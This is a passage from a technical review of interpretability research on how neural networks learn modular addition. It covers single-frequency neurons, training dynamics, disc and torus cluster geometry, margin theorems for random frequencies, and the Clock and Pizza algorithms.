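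Under these conditions, every neuron in a widest-margin network has a single frequency, shared by its two input tables and its output weights. All three are cosines with the same amplitude, and the output phase is the sum of the input phases, φ_L + φ_R, as in Gromov's hand-built solution. Each of the (n − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof uses a formula for what one neuron adds to the average gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose that at frequency f, the neuron's waves have height A_f in the table for a, B_f in the table for b and C_f in the output weights, and that their phases match. The neuron's contribution is then proportional to the sum of A_f · B_f · C_f over all frequencies. Products that combine different frequencies average to zero over all pairs.

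Mixing frequencies therefore wastes norm. If the squared heights in one neuron add up to 3, a single frequency can have all three heights equal to 1, and the contribution is 1. With two equally strong frequencies, every height drops to about 0.71, and the contribution is 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. With k equally strong frequencies, the contribution is 1/√k, so a neuron that mixes four contributes half as much as a single-frequency neuron with the same norm.

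Splitting the mixed neuron into two neurons, one for each frequency, keeps the contribution at 0.71 but lowers the sum of cubed lengths by 29%, which leaves room for larger weights. Ordinary weight decay instead penalises the sum of squares, which stays at 3 after the split, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to networks trained with it. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU.

Morwani and colleagues also trained networks of both kinds. With squared preactivations and the L₂,₃ norm, each neuron's strongest frequency carried almost exactly 100% of the variance in its input tables. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the shares clustered around 90%. Neurons in ReLU networks should therefore be close to single-frequency but not exactly so, and most would probably fail a 99% cutoff.

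The prediction that every frequency appears fits MLPs with one-hot inputs, but it does not fit the networks with learned embeddings that provide the best direct evidence for sinusoids.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers. Their neurons raise the preactivation to the power k, because expanding that power gives a term with one factor from each input. The norm uses the power k + 1 instead of the cube. The required width is 2^(2k − 2) · (n − 1), which equals 4(n − 1) for two inputs and quadruples with each additional input. A widest-margin neuron again has one frequency, and its output phase is the sum of all k input phases.

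Li and colleagues tested this prediction for k = 4 and n = 47 with 2,944 neurons, the width used in the theorem. They trained on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. After training, nearly all the variance in each neuron's input tables was at a single frequency, and the neurons covered the 23 frequencies almost evenly. The prediction holds in at least one larger problem. Li and colleagues note that the theorem may require more neurons than necessary.

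### How one frequency takes over a neuron

A theorem about the best possible network doesn't show that training finds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks how the weights change during training. Its theory assumes one-hot inputs, squared preactivations, training on all pairs, no weight decay and very small starting weights. Both inputs share one table, as in MLP-Add, so each frequency in a neuron has a single input phase φ.

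While all weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. Each neuron then develops independently, because the change in its weights depends only on those weights. Its random starting table contains every frequency, and each frequency grows or shrinks without affecting the others because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal.

Three quantities describe a frequency inside a neuron: the height A of its wave in the input table, the height C of its wave in the output weights, and the misalignment δ = 2φ − φ_out. They change at the rates

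- dA/dt = 2n · A · C · cos δ,
- dC/dt = n · A² · cos δ,
- dδ/dt = −n(4C + A²/C) · sin δ.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

Under the third equation, δ moves towards zero from every starting angle except exactly half a cycle, so the output phase converges to 2φ. This is Gromov's rule for a neuron whose two input phases are equal. The product A² · C · sin δ also stays constant, so the misalignment shrinks as the waves grow. If both heights grow tenfold, sin δ falls to a thousandth of its earlier value.

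The first two equations explain why one frequency pulls ahead. Each wave grows faster when the other is taller, so growth accelerates. Take two perfectly aligned frequencies whose heights start in the ratio 1 to 0.8, with each input wave √2 times as high as its output wave. The equations then give:

| Growth of the stronger frequency | Growth of the weaker frequency | Stronger frequency's share of variance |
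|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | 61% |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 99.9% |

Misalignment slows a frequency's growth. A frequency that starts 60 degrees out of alignment grows at half the rate of an aligned one with the same heights. If it starts more than 90 degrees out, its waves shrink until the phases have turned to within 90 degrees of alignment. The paper proves that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal heights, the one with the smallest misalignment takes over with high probability. It calls this a lottery-ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the outcome.

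The equations hold only while the weights are small, so the starting weights must be tiny for a lead to grow as large as in the last row of the table. Later in training, weight decay can remove what remains of the other frequencies. A ReLU network trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay had memorised them by step 2,200. One frequency already stood out in the neurons, but other components were still visible. These faded as training continued, while the loss on new pairs fell. Testing the neurons as soon as training accuracy is perfect would therefore underestimate how many end up simple.

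### What 512 trained neurons look like

The paper's main experiment trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs for n = 23. Every neuron ended up with a single dominant frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. In a plot of φ_out against 2φ, the points lay along the line φ_out = 2φ. The phases in a cluster were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the heights were similar across neurons. A random table has about 27% of its variance at the strongest of the 11 frequencies, so chance can't explain a clean single-frequency pattern.

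The theory uses squared preactivations and the experiment uses ReLU, but a test in the paper suggests that this difference matters little once the network is trained. Replacing ReLU with |z|, z² or z⁴ after training, without changing the weights, kept accuracy at 100%. Accuracy fell to 4.1% with z and 3.6% with z³, about the chance level of 4.3%. This is because ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. When phases are evenly spread, the ½z parts of different neurons cancel, leaving the |z| part, which is shaped somewhat like z².

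This test concerns what the trained weights can do, not how they formed. During training, ReLU also produces the weak odd multiples of the dominant frequency that flatten the waves. The paper proves that training's push towards each multiple shrinks roughly with the square of that multiple, so the dominant frequency stays much stronger than the others.

The experiment also shows that a network needs neurons with different frequencies, even though each neuron has only one. In networks of 128 neurons built with ideal waves, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. When each neuron has its own input table, random starting weights provide this variety of frequencies. With a learned embedding, all neurons share the same vectors and do not develop independently, and the proofs described here do not cover that case.

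### Deriving the waves from the data

This analysis splits the weights into waves from the start, a choice suggested by earlier experiments. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. When a = x, the correct answer is b + x, so the data link each b to the answer x places further on. Each value of a gives such a shift, and when the weights are small, these shifts determine the main part of each training step. A shift changes the phase of each frequency in a table but never turns one frequency into another. Waves are therefore the natural components for this task, and the method predicts other components for other tasks.

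The paper also covers the case where a and b have separate tables. Each neuron then has three waves at a given frequency, and each wave grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. The phases settle at φ_out = φ_L + φ_R, which gives the doubled phase when φ_L = φ_R. This case is closer to the one-hot MLPs used in most experiments.

Its most useful addition is weight decay. Suppose the three waves are aligned and have the same height r. Then

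dr/dt = K · r² − λ · r,

where K is a constant and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The wave grows only if r is above λ/K. Below that threshold, decay outweighs growth and the wave shrinks towards zero. With unequal heights and phases the condition is more complicated, but it still depends on the starting weights. A neuron survives only if at least one of its frequencies grows fast enough, and the fastest of these becomes dominant. This accounts for the pattern in the paper's GELU networks, where most neurons shrank and the few that grew had one strong frequency.

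The strength of the decay also affected whether the networks learned the rule. With 10% wrong labels and no weight decay, the network memorised every training pair, including the wrong ones, and failed on new pairs. With λ = 0.0001 it solved almost all new pairs, and with λ = 0.001 training failed altogether. Single-frequency neurons are therefore expected in a middle range of weight decay.

The simplified equations describe real training fairly well. Their direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true gradient (1 is a perfect match). In a small test with n = 7 and 50 GELU neurons, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, since only three frequencies were available.

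The other half of the neurons in that test affects how the claim should be worded. It is plausible that most neurons have a single frequency if we count only those that remain active in a wide, trained network, but this can be false if we count all the neurons the network started with.

### A neuron that never settles on a frequency

Neither theory implies that every neuron ends up with a single frequency. Memana (August 2026) studied the smallest possible case, one ReLU neuron with one-hot inputs, trained on all pairs without weight decay. It was an open problem whether such a neuron almost surely settles on one frequency if it is active for at least one pair at the start. Memana proved that this is false for every prime n of 5 or more.

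The construction is easy to follow with numbers. For n = 59, choose these starting weights:

- both input tables have the value 0.1 at 0 and −1 everywhere else,
- the output weight is −1 for answer 0 and 0 for every other answer.

The preactivation is 0.2 for the pair (0, 0) and −0.9 or −2 for all others, so the neuron is active only for (0, 0). There it lowers the score of 0, which is the correct answer.

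Training reduces this error by simultaneously making the neuron less active and raising the output weight for answer 0 relative to the others. Let s be the preactivation for (0, 0), which starts at 0.2, and let g be the gap between the other output weights and the one for answer 0, which starts at 1. Memana shows that g² − s² · n/(2(n − 1)) stays constant. When s reaches zero, g is still 0.99, so the neuron switches off long before its output weights are right. It is then inactive for every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again.

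Each frozen input table is 0 at one position and −1 at all others. Such a table has equal variance at every frequency, so each of the (n − 1)/2 frequencies accounts for 2/(n − 1) of the variance, or 3.4% for n = 59. The output weights also have one value that differs from the rest, so their variance is spread equally across frequencies too.

In an appendix developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana describes a neuron that stays active but memorises one table entry. Its output weight for answer 0 starts out highest, so activity on the pair (0, 0) helps. Training increases both the activity and the output weight without limit. The loss on that pair falls to zero, while every other pair keeps the loss of a uniform guess. The neuron's spectrum again approaches a share of 2/(n − 1) at each frequency.

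Small changes to the starting weights do not alter either outcome, so both have a positive probability under random initialisation. However, both constructions need exactly one active pair at the start, which is extremely unlikely for realistic moduli. If all table entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, counting the orderings of the entries gives a chance of 1 in 252 for n = 5 and about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴ for n = 59. These figures do not estimate how often neurons fail to align, because a neuron might also fail from other starting points.

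Memana's result disproves the claim that training always aligns an initially active ReLU neuron with one frequency. It does not contradict the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which requires at least 4(n − 1) neurons that square their preactivations. It also does not show that such failures are common in wide networks, where the other neurons reduce the errors and so change each neuron's gradient. Both constructions rely on ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs, so the question remains open for functions such as softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that is positive everywhere.

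Memorising neurons are more relevant to testing than dead neurons because the usual procedure removes dead neurons before computing any scores. A neuron that responds to a single pair would remain and get a very low variance share. Weight decay would keep its weights from growing without limit but might not remove it. When an active neuron has a flat spectrum, its grid of preactivations is worth checking for an isolated peak.

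### Changing the learning rule

The number of frequencies a network uses and the number each neuron uses can change in opposite directions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows this by changing how strongly each neuron learns. The experiments use one-hot ReLU networks with n = 31 and two layers of 256 neurons, trained on 60% of the pairs. Under the standard rule, backpropagation with Adam, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. The modified rule, credit equalization, rescales the gradient for each first-layer neuron's input weights to the layer's average gradient length without changing its direction.

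This change brought many more neurons into use. Judged by the size of their output weights, the effective number of first-layer neurons rose from about 154 to 254 of 256. Accuracy on new pairs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The paper then kept only the strongest frequencies in the input weights and measured the accuracy again:

| Frequencies kept, out of 15 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
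| Standard rule | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit equalization | 14% | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% | 96% |

The equalized networks needed more frequencies to reach the same accuracy. The strongest frequencies still mattered most, since six random ones gave only 40% accuracy under the standard rule and 43% with equalization.

Although the network as a whole relied on more frequencies, the typical neuron came closer to having just one. The average share of a neuron's input-weight variance at its strongest frequency rose from 67% to 88%, compared with about 17% for random weights.

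Neurons that the standard rule leaves nearly unused could account for this increase. About 84 of the 256 had very small output weights. If the other 172 already averaged a share of 88%, the unused ones would need to average only 22% to bring the overall figure down to 67%. That is close to the share for random weights, which is what we would expect if these neurons had never developed a dominant frequency. Comparing the two groups' shares directly would test this explanation.

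The paper's own experiments support the role of weight decay. Reducing the decay for neurons with small gradients, without changing the gradients, spread the output weights as evenly as credit equalization did. Scaling the gradient and the decay together left the network as concentrated as before. Concentration therefore depends on the size of a neuron's gradient relative to its decay, much like the survival threshold in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. A low average share may thus reflect many neurons below that threshold, even if the neurons the network uses each have a single frequency.

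## From simple neurons to a few dimensions

If every neuron in a frequency cluster is a sum of two waves of the same frequency, the neurons can differ only in the phases and heights of those waves, so their preactivations are highly redundant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that two or four numbers per input pair can represent the preactivations of a whole cluster, however many neurons it has.

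### Factoring a cluster's table

Write θ_a for 2πfa/n and θ_b for 2πfb/n. The rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y turns a simple neuron's preactivation into

cos φ_L · cos θ_a − sin φ_L · sin θ_a + cos φ_R · cos θ_b − sin φ_R · sin θ_b.

Each product has one factor that depends only on the neuron and one that depends only on the input pair. The input factors, cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, are the same for every neuron in the cluster. For n = 59 and a cluster of 200 neurons, the full table X has 3,481 rows and 200 columns, or 696,200 entries. It equals the product VW, where V holds the four input factors for each pair and W holds the four multipliers for each neuron. Together, V and W have 14,724 entries. The rank of X, or its number of dimensions, is the smallest number of columns V can have in such a product, so here it is at most four.

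If the two phases of each neuron are equal, φ_L = φ_R = φ, the expression shrinks to

cos φ · (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θ_a + sin θ_b),

and two dimensions are enough.

Each row of V gives the coordinates of one input pair, so each pair can be plotted as a point. With equal phases, the point for (a, b) is the sum of two points on a circle of radius 1. Its distance from the centre is 2|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|, which is 2 when a = b and nearly 0 when a and b are half a cycle apart, so the points fill a disc. The pairs (a, b) and (b, a) give the same point, so the 3,481 pairs give 1,770 distinct points.

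With four coordinates, a has one circle and b has another, and together they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. All 3,481 points are distinct, and each is √2 from the centre. Two angles locate any point on the torus, but PCA and similar linear methods count four dimensions because the surface curves through all four. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened version of the torus.

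### When a cluster has two dimensions and when it has four

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state the result as a theorem about random phases. The table has rank 2 if φ_L and φ_R are perfectly correlated, meaning equal, and otherwise has rank 4 with probability 1. The upper limit of 4 follows from the expansion alone and holds for any phases and heights. But the theorem's second case is too broad, because the rank is not 4 with probability 1 in every case where the phases are not perfectly correlated.

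The theorem requires at least two neurons, but a table with two or three columns cannot have rank 4, so four dimensions need at least four neurons. This seldom matters in these networks because their clusters of simple neurons are usually larger.

A fixed offset between the phases is a more interesting exception. If φ_R = φ_L + δ for every neuron, with the same δ throughout, the preactivation is

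cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + δ + φ).

This is the equal-phase case again, with θ_b + δ in place of θ_b, so the cluster has two dimensions and forms a disc. The only change is that, for pairs at the edge of the disc, a and b now differ by a fixed amount instead of being equal. Opposite phases, φ_R = −φ_L, also give two dimensions.

The theorem also requires the possible pairs (φ_L, φ_R) to cover a region with positive area. This would exclude pairs with a fixed offset, because they lie on a line, which has no area. It would also exclude the theorem's own first case, equal phases, for the same reason. In a version without these problems, a cluster has as many dimensions as W has linearly independent columns. For an odd modulus, four or more neurons with independent phases from a continuous distribution then give exactly four dimensions.

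An even modulus adds one special case. For n = 66 and f = 33, the sine is zero at every whole number, so only the cosines remain. The cluster then has at most two dimensions, or one if the phases are equal.

### Clusters in trained networks

To test the prediction, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the neurons by dominant frequency. They write each neuron's grid as a column of 3,481 numbers and place the columns of each cluster side by side. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions called components: first the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Biases have no effect because PCA first subtracts each column's average.

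They show one cluster for each architecture:

| Network | Frequency of the cluster | Variance in the leading components |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | 27 | over 99% in the first two |
| Constant-attention transformer | 17 | over 99% in the first two |
| Learned-attention transformer | 21 | over 99% in the first two |
| MLP-Concat | 22 | about 25% in each of the first four |

The two transformers are models that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of "Pizza" and "Clock".

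Some of these results tell us more about training than others. In MLP-Add, the tables for a and b are identical by design, so a cluster of simple neurons has to form a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the constant-attention transformer also has difficulty learning unequal phases. The learned-attention transformer is more informative because the "Clock" account predicts neurons that receive waves in a + b.

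Two dimensions alone would not settle that question, because waves in a + b with a single frequency also span two dimensions. Those waves form a circle with only 59 distinct points, since all pairs with the same sum coincide. The plot for the learned-attention transformer shows a filled disc, like the one for MLP-Add. A cluster with substantial amounts of both plain and second-order waves would need at least four dimensions, but the first two leave less than 1% of the variance for second-order terms, secondary frequencies and noise combined.

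The percentages also indicate how closely the phases match. Suppose the phases φ_L are spread evenly around the circle and all waves have the same height. Let R be the average cosine of the difference between a neuron's two phases, when the differences are scattered evenly around zero. The first two components then carry (1 + R)/2 of the variance, and the next two carry the rest. For normally distributed differences, this gives:

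| Standard deviation of the phase difference | Variance in the first two components |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 10° | 99.2% |
| 20° | 97.0% |
| 30° | 93.6% |
| 60° | 78.9% |
| 90° | 64.6% |
| independent phases | 50% |

A share above 99% therefore allows a typical difference of up to about 11 degrees, or nearly two positions on the relabelled circle of 59 inputs. Real clusters can lie anywhere between the exact disc and the even torus, so the choice between two and four dimensions depends partly on how much variance one is willing to ignore.

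The even split in MLP-Concat is also a partial check on the assumption that the waves in a and b have equal heights. If the wave in a were three times as high in every neuron, the four shares would be 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The observed shares of about 25% each rule this out for the cluster as a whole, although some neurons could still have a higher wave in a and others a higher wave in b.

One cluster per architecture is a small sample, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support the pattern with phase statistics and topological measurements from many more networks.

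### What the two shapes mean for the answer

The shape of a cluster affects how strongly it responds to different inputs. In a disc cluster with evenly spread phases, the average neuron output after ReLU is proportional to the input pair's distance from the centre. It is about 0.64 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b are half a cycle apart. In a torus cluster with independent phases, the average is about 0.41 for every pair.

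Trained clusters follow this pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summed the outputs of all neurons in each of the four clusters. In MLP-Add and both transformers, the total was highest along the line a = b and fell with distance from that line. In MLP-Concat, the total was nearly the same for all pairs.

A disc cluster also gives some support to wrong answers. With w = 2πf/n and neurons that square their preactivations, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

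½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

The first wave peaks at the correct answer, but the others peak at 2a and 2b. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that when a network of this kind uses all frequencies equally, its logits have one peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The correct answer therefore still has the highest logit when a and b differ, and all three peaks coincide when a = b. In a torus cluster with independent phases, the two extra waves average out.

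### Counting the dimensions of a layer

Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the dimensions of separate clusters add up. For n = 59 the totals are:

| Frequencies in the layer | Disc clusters | Torus clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 29 (all) | 58 | 116 |

With five frequencies, 10 or 20 dimensions describe the preactivations of 1,024 simple neurons. With all 29, the description doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, because the additive first layer of an MLP has at most 116 once the averages are removed, 58 for the function of a and 58 for the function of b. A one-hot layer with random weights also has 116 dimensions.

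A layer therefore has low dimension because it uses few frequencies. Simple neurons are neither sufficient nor necessary for low dimension. They are not sufficient because each neuron can have one frequency while the layer as a whole uses all of them. This happened in the one-hot networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* with n = 23. Those networks used the same table for both inputs, so each of the 11 frequencies contributed two dimensions, for a total of 22, the maximum for such a network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similar result for a more general form of modular addition, where each neuron kept a single frequency and the neurons were spread evenly over all the available ones.

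Simple neurons are also not necessary for a layer to have few dimensions. If every neuron in an MLP-Concat layer mixed the same five frequencies in its own random proportions, no neuron would be simple, but the layer would still have at most 20 dimensions. A learned embedding with only five frequencies is enough to impose this limit, because the embedding vectors then vary in only ten dimensions and no first-layer weights can produce a frequency that the embedding lacks.

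Simple neurons also make it possible to divide the layer into parts. In the mixed layer, every neuron involves every frequency, and describing one neuron takes 20 multipliers. In a layer of simple neurons, 16 of those 20 multipliers are zero for each neuron, so a researcher can study each cluster separately and plot it in two or four dimensions.

PCA does not find this division reliably without the grouping step, because it orders components by variance and two neighbouring components can belong to different frequencies. McCracken and colleagues show this in the embedding of an MLP with n = 91. The first two components both had frequency 35, and plotting one against the other gave a circle. The 91 points fell into 13 groups of seven because 35 and 91 share the factor 7. The third component had frequency 8, and plotting it against the first gave a looping pattern called a Lissajous curve.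 Zhong and colleagues had found such non-circular embeddings but could not explain them. McCracken and colleagues conclude that they appear when the two plotted components come from different clusters.

PCA can also mix the frequencies of two components with nearly the same variance, because any rotation of the two axes explains the data equally well. Grouping the neurons first avoids both problems.

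Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, report even stronger compression. For n = 97, they find that both the embedding vectors and the output weights lie close to a circle in two dimensions, which corresponds to a single frequency. Theories of how classifiers behave late in training predict instead that the 97 classes will be as far apart as possible, which takes 96 dimensions. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to weight decay. In their analysis, the 96-dimensional arrangement improves the loss by only a limited amount, while the circle reduces the penalty on the weights by an amount that grows with the number of classes.

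This argument compares two extremes, and most of the trained networks described here that have learned embeddings fall between them. A network with five frequencies, for example, needs ten dimensions for its embedding. Tan and colleagues also present the circle as a regular finding of earlier studies, including one by Nanda and colleagues, whose main network relied on five frequencies. But a plot of the first two principal components can show a clean circle no matter how many other frequencies the embedding contains.

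### Why a few frequencies can be enough

Suppose each cluster adds a wave of height 1 to the logits. With m frequencies f_1, …, f_m, the score of answer c is

h(c) = cos(2πf_1(a + b − c)/n) + … + cos(2πf_m(a + b − c)/n).

The correct answer scores m, because every cosine is 1 for it. With only one frequency and n = 59, the best wrong answers score 0.994, so the correct answer scores higher by less than 0.006.

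A second frequency helps because it ranks the wrong answers differently. At frequency 14, one of the highest-scoring wrong answers is 38 places after the correct one. Frequency 5 gives that answer a score of only 0.19, so adding it widens the gap between the two from 0.006 to 0.82. A wrong answer can come close to the correct answer's score only if it scores high at every frequency, which becomes less likely with more frequencies.

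McCracken and colleagues turn this into a theorem about randomly chosen frequencies. Choose a margin δ between 0 and 1 and a probability ρ. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores more than δm below the correct one. For ρ = ½ and δ = π/e³ ≈ 0.156, the condition becomes simply

m > ln n.

For n = 59, ln n is about 4.1, so five frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin above 0.78. A 90% chance requires six frequencies, and a 99% chance requires eight. The number needed grows slowly with the modulus. For n = 1,000,000, an even chance requires 14.

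The proof starts with a wrong answer d places from the correct one. For a cluster with frequency f, let x be the distance from fd/n to the nearest whole number. That cluster scores the wrong answer 1 − cos(2πx) lower than the correct one. The proof replaces this amount by 2π²x², which is accurate for small x. A wrong answer is then a threat only if x is small for all m frequencies at once. Geometrically, the frequencies divided by n form a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the bad choices lie in small balls within the cube. Adding up the volumes of the balls for all d up to n/2 limits the probability of failure to about

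n / (2Γ(m/2 + 1)) · (δm/2π)^(m/2),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions.

This argument is partly heuristic, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the frequencies as continuous, although they are whole numbers. The approximation that replaces the cosine also overstates the loss for wrong answers, which is an error in the unsafe direction. The true loss is 1 at x = ¼ and 2 at x = ½, but the approximation gives 1.23 and 4.93.

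The final step errs in the other direction. It uses a rough approximation of Γ that is about four times too small for m = 5, and this makes the condition on m stricter than necessary. With the exact Γ, the volume formula gives these estimates for n = 59 and δ = 0.156:

| Number of random frequencies | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required margin | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Estimated chance of falling short | 45% | 15% | 5% | 2% |

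The chance of failure with five frequencies is therefore closer to 5% than to 50%. These estimates still rely on the other two simplifications, but they make it plausible that a handful of frequencies gives a usable margin.

The formula for h(c) also assumes that each cluster contributes at full height for every input pair. This is reasonable for torus clusters, but a disc cluster's contribution is multiplied by |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|. In a network with disc clusters at frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the four factors are about 0.03, 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98 when a and b are 27 apart, so the correct answer scores 2.1 instead of 4. The theorem is therefore too optimistic for MLP-Add and the transformers, where only two or three of the clusters contribute much for some pairs.

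### Enough frequencies and the best number of frequencies

Perfect accuracy does not require more than one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a proof for ReLU neurons with random phases that allows any nonzero frequencies, including the same one for every neuron. With enough neurons, the unwanted terms become smaller than even a margin of 0.006. A rough calculation for n = 59 puts the required width at tens of thousands of neurons. McCracken and colleagues found trained networks with a single frequency, but only rarely and with unusual training settings. They attribute this rarity to the poor margins of such solutions.

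At the other extreme, when all 29 frequencies are used, the cosines almost cancel for every wrong answer. Each wrong answer scores exactly −½ and the correct one scores 29, a margin of slightly more than 1 per frequency. This agrees with the theorem by Morwani and colleagues, in which the network with the widest margin uses every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compared networks that were built from ideal waves and had the same number of neurons. The gap between right and wrong answers was largest when the network used all frequencies with evenly spread phases.

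A few frequencies are thus enough, but more would give a wider margin. The margin theorem explains how a network with five frequencies can work, but not why training stops at five.

### How many frequencies networks learn

McCracken and colleagues found that single-layer MLPs with one-hot inputs learn all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies (n/2 rounded down), while MLPs with a learned embedding learn only a handful. They tested the eight moduli from 59 to 66, with 1,024 neurons in each layer. Adding a second layer reduced the number of frequencies in the same way, even with one-hot inputs. Earlier studies of networks with embeddings had typically found three to seven frequencies.

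The effect of depth shows that the reduction can have causes other than the embedding. In a deep one-hot network, the first layer has access to every frequency, so the reduction must come from the learned weights. The first-layer weights may act like an embedding, since they turn each number into a list of values that all later neurons share.

An experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) shows how the input can limit the frequencies directly. The researchers represented each number from 0 to 19 by a shifted copy of one fixed list, built from waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5. One-hot encoding is the special case in which the list has a single 1 and so contains every frequency equally. The network's neurons squared their preactivations. The network learned the waves in successive steps, and its neurons grouped by frequency with different phases. With three frequencies, such a layer has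 at most 12 dimensions. A learned embedding can also limit the layer this way once it contains only a few frequencies, but this does not explain why training leaves out the others.

The drop is less complete in some deep networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the two-layer one-hot networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies, about twice ln 31 (3.4). That count would leave out any weaker frequencies that make little difference.

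McCracken and colleagues also tested whether the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. A logarithmic curve fitted the average number of frequencies very well for all three architectures.

Other settings changed along with the modulus, however. From the smallest to the largest MLP, the weight decay fell by a factor of 10,000 and the learning rate by a factor of 100. The width grew in proportion to the modulus, and the share of pairs used for training dropped from 100% to 60%. McCracken and colleagues found that width and other settings affect the number of frequencies, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the modulus. It does show that networks can solve the task for moduli in the thousands with far fewer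 than n/2 frequencies. In these networks, the layer has few dimensions compared with both its width and the space of all additive functions.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues interpret these clusters as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor greater than 1, the remainders for those factors determine the answer. For n = 91 = 7 × 13, the sum 20 + 30 = 50 has remainder 1 modulo 7 and remainder 11 modulo 13. The seven numbers below 91 with remainder 11 modulo 13 (11, 24, 37, 50, 63, 76 and 89) form a group called a coset. Only 50 is also in the coset of numbers with remainder 1 modulo 7, so the two cosets together identify the answer.

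A cluster whose frequency is a multiple of 7 can work with exact cosets of this kind, because its waves have the same value at all seven numbers. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors and so no useful exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours in the relabelled order. For frequency 14, where neighbours are 38 apart, the numbers closest to 50 are

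33, 12, 50, 29, 8.

If 50 is the correct answer, the cluster gives these five numbers scores between 0.98 and 1. For frequency 5, where neighbours are 12 apart, the corresponding list is 26, 38, 50, 3, 15. The two lists have only 50 in common.

Adding the clusters' waves works like a gradual version of this intersection. A cosine is above ½ for a third of its cycle, so each cluster strongly supports about a third of the answers. If four clusters were independent, on average fewer than one of the 59 answers would have strong support from all four. Tripling the modulus would require about one more cluster, which gives an intuitive reason for the logarithm in the margin theorem.

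McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets. But the definition of an approximate coset sets no limit on the length of the run, so a run can include half of all the numbers or more. Any wave of a single frequency is positive on such a run, so the result restates the simple-neuron model in different terms. They say the proof is short because the definition is so powerful. Approximate cosets are more useful for describing how the clusters narrow down the answer together.

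Evidence that networks prefer exact cosets is mixed. In 5,000 networks trained with n = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that all architectures favoured frequencies that sort the inputs into exact cosets. For n = 91, however, each frequency appeared about equally often over 100,000 training runs, as it did for the prime modulus 89. They adopted approximate cosets because of this even distribution and because neurons with and without exact cosets showed no clear difference.

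## Phases and shapes across many trained networks

Within a cluster, simple neurons differ mainly in their two phases, and these phases determine whether the cluster forms a disc or a torus. Researchers can therefore compare architectures by collecting phases from hundreds of trained networks, without reverse-engineering each one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use this approach to challenge the well-known claim that two very similar transformers learn different algorithms for modular addition.

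### Clock and Pizza

Both algorithms that Zhong and colleagues describe first place each number a on a circle at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πf/n. In the Clock algorithm, attention multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b, which gives the point on the circle at angle w(a + b).

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

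All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. The network can find the right slices with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, so the network can approximate the cosine of w(a + b) from the cosine and sine of half that angle.

The two algorithms give answer c these scores:

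- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a single Pizza circuit unreliable when a and b are about half a cycle apart.

Zhong and colleagues introduced two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Pizza averages the two inputs, which treats them alike, so it should score close to 1. Clock should score lower because it multiplies them, so the effect of changing one input depends on the other.

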